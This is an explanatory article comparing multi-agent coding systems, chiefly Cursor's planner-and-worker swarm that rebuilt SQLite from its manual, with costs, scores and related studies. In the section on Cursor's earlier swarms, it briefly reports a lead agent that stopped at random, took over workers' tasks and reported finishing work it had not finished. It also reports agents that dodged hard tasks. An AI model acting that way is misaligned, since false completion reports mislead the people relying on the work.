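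The agents received the 835-page SQLite manual but no source code, tests, working copy of SQLite or internet access. Lin graded their databases with sqllogictest, a suite of several million queries with known answers. Nobody told the agents that the suite existed. The score is the share of queries that a database answers correctly.

### How the swarm divides the work

One planner starts with the whole goal and hands out pieces of it. If a piece is still too big, another planner divides it further. For a database, the first planner might separate the code that interprets queries from the code that stores data, and a second planner might then split storage into files, indexes and recovery after a crash. Planners leave all the coding to workers, who write the smallest pieces and do no planning.

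Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes a version in which each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner a report of what it did, any potential problems and where it departed from its instructions. The planner can then change the plan and assign different tasks.

Lin suspects that the swarm benefits more from short contexts than from working in parallel. A planner's context doesn't fill up with code, and a worker's context contains little besides its own piece of the task. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

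### Scores and costs

After four hours, the four main runs scored between 73% and 85%, and all eventually reached 100%. Lin gives only some of the costs in the text. The others come from Cursor's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

| Planner | Workers | Cost | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 | 100% |
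| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 | 100% |
| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 | 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 | graded only informally |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 | graded only informally |

The cheapest mix cost an eighth as much as GPT-5.5 throughout, but those runs had different planners. With the same planner, replacing Opus workers with Composer cut the cost by a factor of 3.8, and replacing Fable workers cut it by a factor of nine. These are the fairest comparisons in the table, but Lin draws no conclusions about the quality of the Opus-only and Fable-only runs. (Lin says only that these models ran "on their own", which apparently means that each filled both roles.)

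Workers accounted for at least 69% of the tokens in every run and over 90% in most. They cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the run that paired Opus with Composer. The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, 5.7 times the 2.6 billion in the Opus and Composer run, while its average cost per token was only 1.4 times as high. The Decoder nevertheless attributes the gap in worker costs almost entirely to prices.

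Cursor reported one run per mix, so GPT-5.5's high token use could be due to the model, the prompts or chance. Prompts clearly affected the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which Cursor had wanted to use. It reacted more strongly to emphatic wording and fell into runaway loops, and the developers had no time to adjust the prompts.

The run with the stronger planner, Fable 5, cost two-thirds more than the run with Opus 4.8. Fable costs about twice as much per token, but it used so few tokens that planning cost slightly less. Its workers, however, used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers, perhaps because Fable's shorter plans left them more to figure out.

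The experiment provides little evidence about weak models, because Composer 2.5 is cheap but not weak. According to The Decoder, it does about as well on benchmarks as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Lin reports no run with Composer as both planner and worker, so the results don't show whether it needed a frontier planner. Using Grok 4.5 for everything cost only 44% more than the cheapest mix.

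### What a perfect score leaves out

A database can answer every query correctly and still lose data in a power failure. SQLite's developers use sqllogictest as one of four main sets of tests. The others simulate crashes in the middle of a write, full disks, damaged files and malicious input. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) lists what is missing from the code Cursor published from the Opus-only run, including a command-line program, an interface for programs written in C, and file locks to protect the data when two programs open the same database.

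The final program from the Opus and Composer run has 4,645 lines of what Lin calls engine code, while SQLite has about 156,000 lines of C. Either Lin counted only part of the new program, or the program leaves out much of what SQLite does.

The agents never saw the project's test suite. They had to rely on the manual, Rust's strict compiler, reviews by other agents and whatever tests they wrote themselves. *Cursor Agent Swarms* therefore isn't quite right to warn that the approach depends on a huge test suite, which most software doesn't have. The suite did help Cursor's developers, who had tried the same task with an earlier swarm and may have tuned the new one to it.

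The task was also favorable because the manual specifies almost everything the database should do, whereas most companies are still working out what their product should be. The models had also very likely seen SQLite's source code in training, since it is public.

Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agents and makes Composer, and Lin calls Grok 4.5 "our" model because Elon Musk's SpaceX recently bought Cursor's parent company. So the two cheapest arrangements in the table both use the company's own models. Outsiders can inspect the code from the Opus-only run, but Cursor doesn't appear to have published the code from the mixed runs.

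### Locks, bottlenecks and 70,000 conflicts

Cursor's first swarm had no planners. As Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, all the agents had equal status and chose their own tasks from a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file, claim a task and release the lock, so that no two agents took the same task. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

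The developers then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if another agent had changed the file after the first agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided the hard tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole project.

Assigning roles solved that problem but created others. In one version, a planner wrote a complete plan, a lead agent gave the tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether to start another round. Each round lasted until the slowest worker finished. In the next version, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed, merged and sometimes wrote code. It stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and reported that it had finished when it hadn't.

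Strict checks also caused trouble. An agent that inspected every change before accepting it couldn't keep up with hundreds of workers. When the developers required every change to leave the program free of errors, a single typo could stop the whole swarm, and many agents would try to fix it at once. Lin reports that it worked better to tolerate a small, steady number of errors and repair them before release. A step check that adds little overhead for five functions can become a bottleneck when hundreds of agents must pass it.

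The swarm, whose planners could create other planners, wrote a web browser of over a million lines in about a week, though the browser was far from polished. The same design broke down on SQLite. The table compares this design with the July version when Grok 4.5 was both planner and worker. A commit is a saved change, and a merge conflict occurs when two agents' changes clash.

| | Old swarm | New swarm |
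|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 in under two hours | under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

Three of the old swarm's 54 packages handled SQL because planners had unknowingly duplicated one another's work. In the new swarm, a planner must settle design questions before it delegates, so that no two planners below it answer the same question differently. Agents record these decisions in shared documents, and the compiler checks the code's references to them. A separate agent resolves conflicts, and the system blocks changes to an oversized file until another agent splits it.

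With the same models and four hours each, the old swarm scored between 11% and 77%, and the new one scored between 73% and 85%. Cursor changed many things at once, so these figures don't show which change helped most.

### How much coordination costs

Among n agents of equal status, n(n − 1)/2 pairs may have to agree, which is 190 pairs for 20 agents. If every agent except the top planner answers to one planner, 20 agents need only 19 links.

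*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams a lead agent directed the others, in some the agents debated, and in some they worked separately. Every arrangement had the same total token budget. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
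|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Fixing GitHub issues | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read a company's official filings while another follows the news. Crafting steps have to happen in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted it. A team of three agents split the same job into the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although only the agent doing the crafting had anything useful to do.

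Teams took between 58% and 515% more turns than a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns for n agents with the formula

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724,

which predicts 157 turns for ten agents. A single agent averaged seven. On a fixed budget, each agent in a larger team therefore has less room to think. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

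These results are consistent with the trouble Cursor had with equal agents, but they don't show how a swarm using billions of tokens would perform. The budgets averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt, the models date from 2025, and each GitHub result rests on only 20 issues.

On the web task, teams with a weak lead agent and strong helpers did better than teams with a strong lead and weak helpers in all three model families, which conflicts with Cursor's choice of roles. Helpers that search the web have to judge their findings themselves, whereas Cursor's workers get detailed instructions and a compiler that catches many of their mistakes.

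Adding agents also lowered success in *CooperBench*, where pairs had already done worse than one agent writing both features. On 46 of its easier tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of this drop may come from having more features to get right. If each agent wrote one feature and succeeded independently of the others, the two-agent rate would imply success rates of about 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The gap between these rates and the actual ones is a rough measure of how much coordination problems lowered success.

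The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but didn't clearly raise success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed the values their code should use. In 42% of the 50 failures that the researchers examined by hand, an agent had information about its partner's work but acted as if that work didn't exist. Conflicts occurred in 29% of runs that began with a plan and 51% of the others, which supports Cursor's rule of settling the design first. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) similarly suggests that structured coordination can limit the overhead of adding agents.

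### A small application, with and without a second model

AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmarks*, a programmer's test from April 2026, found little reason to combine models. The task was to build a small chat application with the web framework Rails, and the results were scored out of 100. In the first round, the prompt urged the main model to hand work to a cheaper one, but it did not do so in any of the seven setups. Later rounds barred the main model from writing code.

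| Planner | Code writer | Score | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Opus 4.7 | 97 | $4 | 18 |
| Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6, run as a separate program | 97 | $5–7 | 30–40 |
| Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.6 | 95 | $3–4 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with less reasoning | 94 | $1–3 | 30 |
| Opus 4.7 | GLM 5.1 | 93 | $0.50 plus a subscription | 13 |
| Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | $5.77 | 25 |
| Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 | 90 | $3.49 | 19 |

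No pair beat Opus alone on both quality and cost. Several pairs were cheaper, and one of those was also faster, although AkitaOnRails calls Opus alone the best on every measure. The exact savings are uncertain because an earlier table in the same post gives $1.10 instead of $4 for what seems to be the same Opus run. Each pair also has only one reported run, so differences of two or three points mean little.

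Opus's plans helped weaker models write better code. GLM 5.1 scored 46 alone and 93 with Opus as planner, Qwen 3.6 Plus rose from 71 to 94, and Kimi K2.6 rose from 87 to 97. GLM had failed alone mainly because it invented commands for a software library, and Opus's instructions included the real ones. But the planning cost more than it saved. In the two runs where Opus directed a separate program, its planning cost about $11 and the other models' code cost about $1. Plans for single GitHub issues also cost more than they saved.

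The parts of this application depend closely on one another, so Opus had to read each result before giving the next instruction. AkitaOnRails expects a pair to do better when one plan covers many similar jobs, such as making the same change in 50 files. SQLite is also large enough to spread the cost of a plan over a lot of code, but the Opus planner still accounted for about two-thirds of the cheapest run's bill.

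The test also shows how easy it is to credit the wrong model for a mixed system's work. Opus had written all the code for several applications that DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed to have completed. A software incompatibility had stopped DeepSeek after its first reply each time.

### Structure that newer models no longer need

A way of dividing work that helps one model may be unnecessary for the next. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes how, as its models improved, it removed parts of a system that built whole applications from a short request. In the system, a planner expanded the request into a specification, a generator wrote one feature at a time in stages called sprints, and an evaluator used the finished feature as a customer would and reported bugs.

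A single Claude Opus 4.5 agent was asked to build a tool for making retro video games, but the characters in it didn't respond to the controls. The divided system, using the same model, produced a playable game and cost more than 20 times as much.

The developer reconsidered each part as new models came out:

- **Fresh contexts.** Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when its context was filling up, so an earlier system had repeatedly replaced the agent with a new one that read a handover note. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the developer left the replacements out of the new system from the start.
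- **Sprints.** Opus 4.6 could build the whole application without having the work divided into features.
- **The evaluator.** With Opus 4.6, one check at the end replaced the check after each sprint. It was still worth its cost for the parts that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do reliably, but not for easier ones.
- **The planner.** The developer kept it, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features.

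The planner that remained mostly decides what to build. It is instructed to avoid technical detail, since a mistake there could spread through all the later work. So the step that Opus 4.6 made unnecessary was splitting up the coding itself.

This evidence is one developer's judgment of a few applications, and Anthropic benefits if customers believe that its newer models need less help. The post also reports no tests of cheaper models, which might still need the sprints. It doesn't contradict Cursor's experience, because Anthropic removed structure that kept a single agent on track, while most of Cursor's new rules keep many agents from interfering with one another. The old swarm needed such rules even with Grok 4.5.

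Newer models may also be able to decide when to delegate work. In July, Willison (2026) told Fable to choose a suitable cheaper model for each coding task and run it as a separate agent. Fable saved this instruction in a memory file and added that design and review should stay with the main model. Opus 4.7 hadn't followed similar instructions in April, but Fable did, and Willison's usage allowance ran down more slowly than before. Willison didn't measure whether the code was as good.
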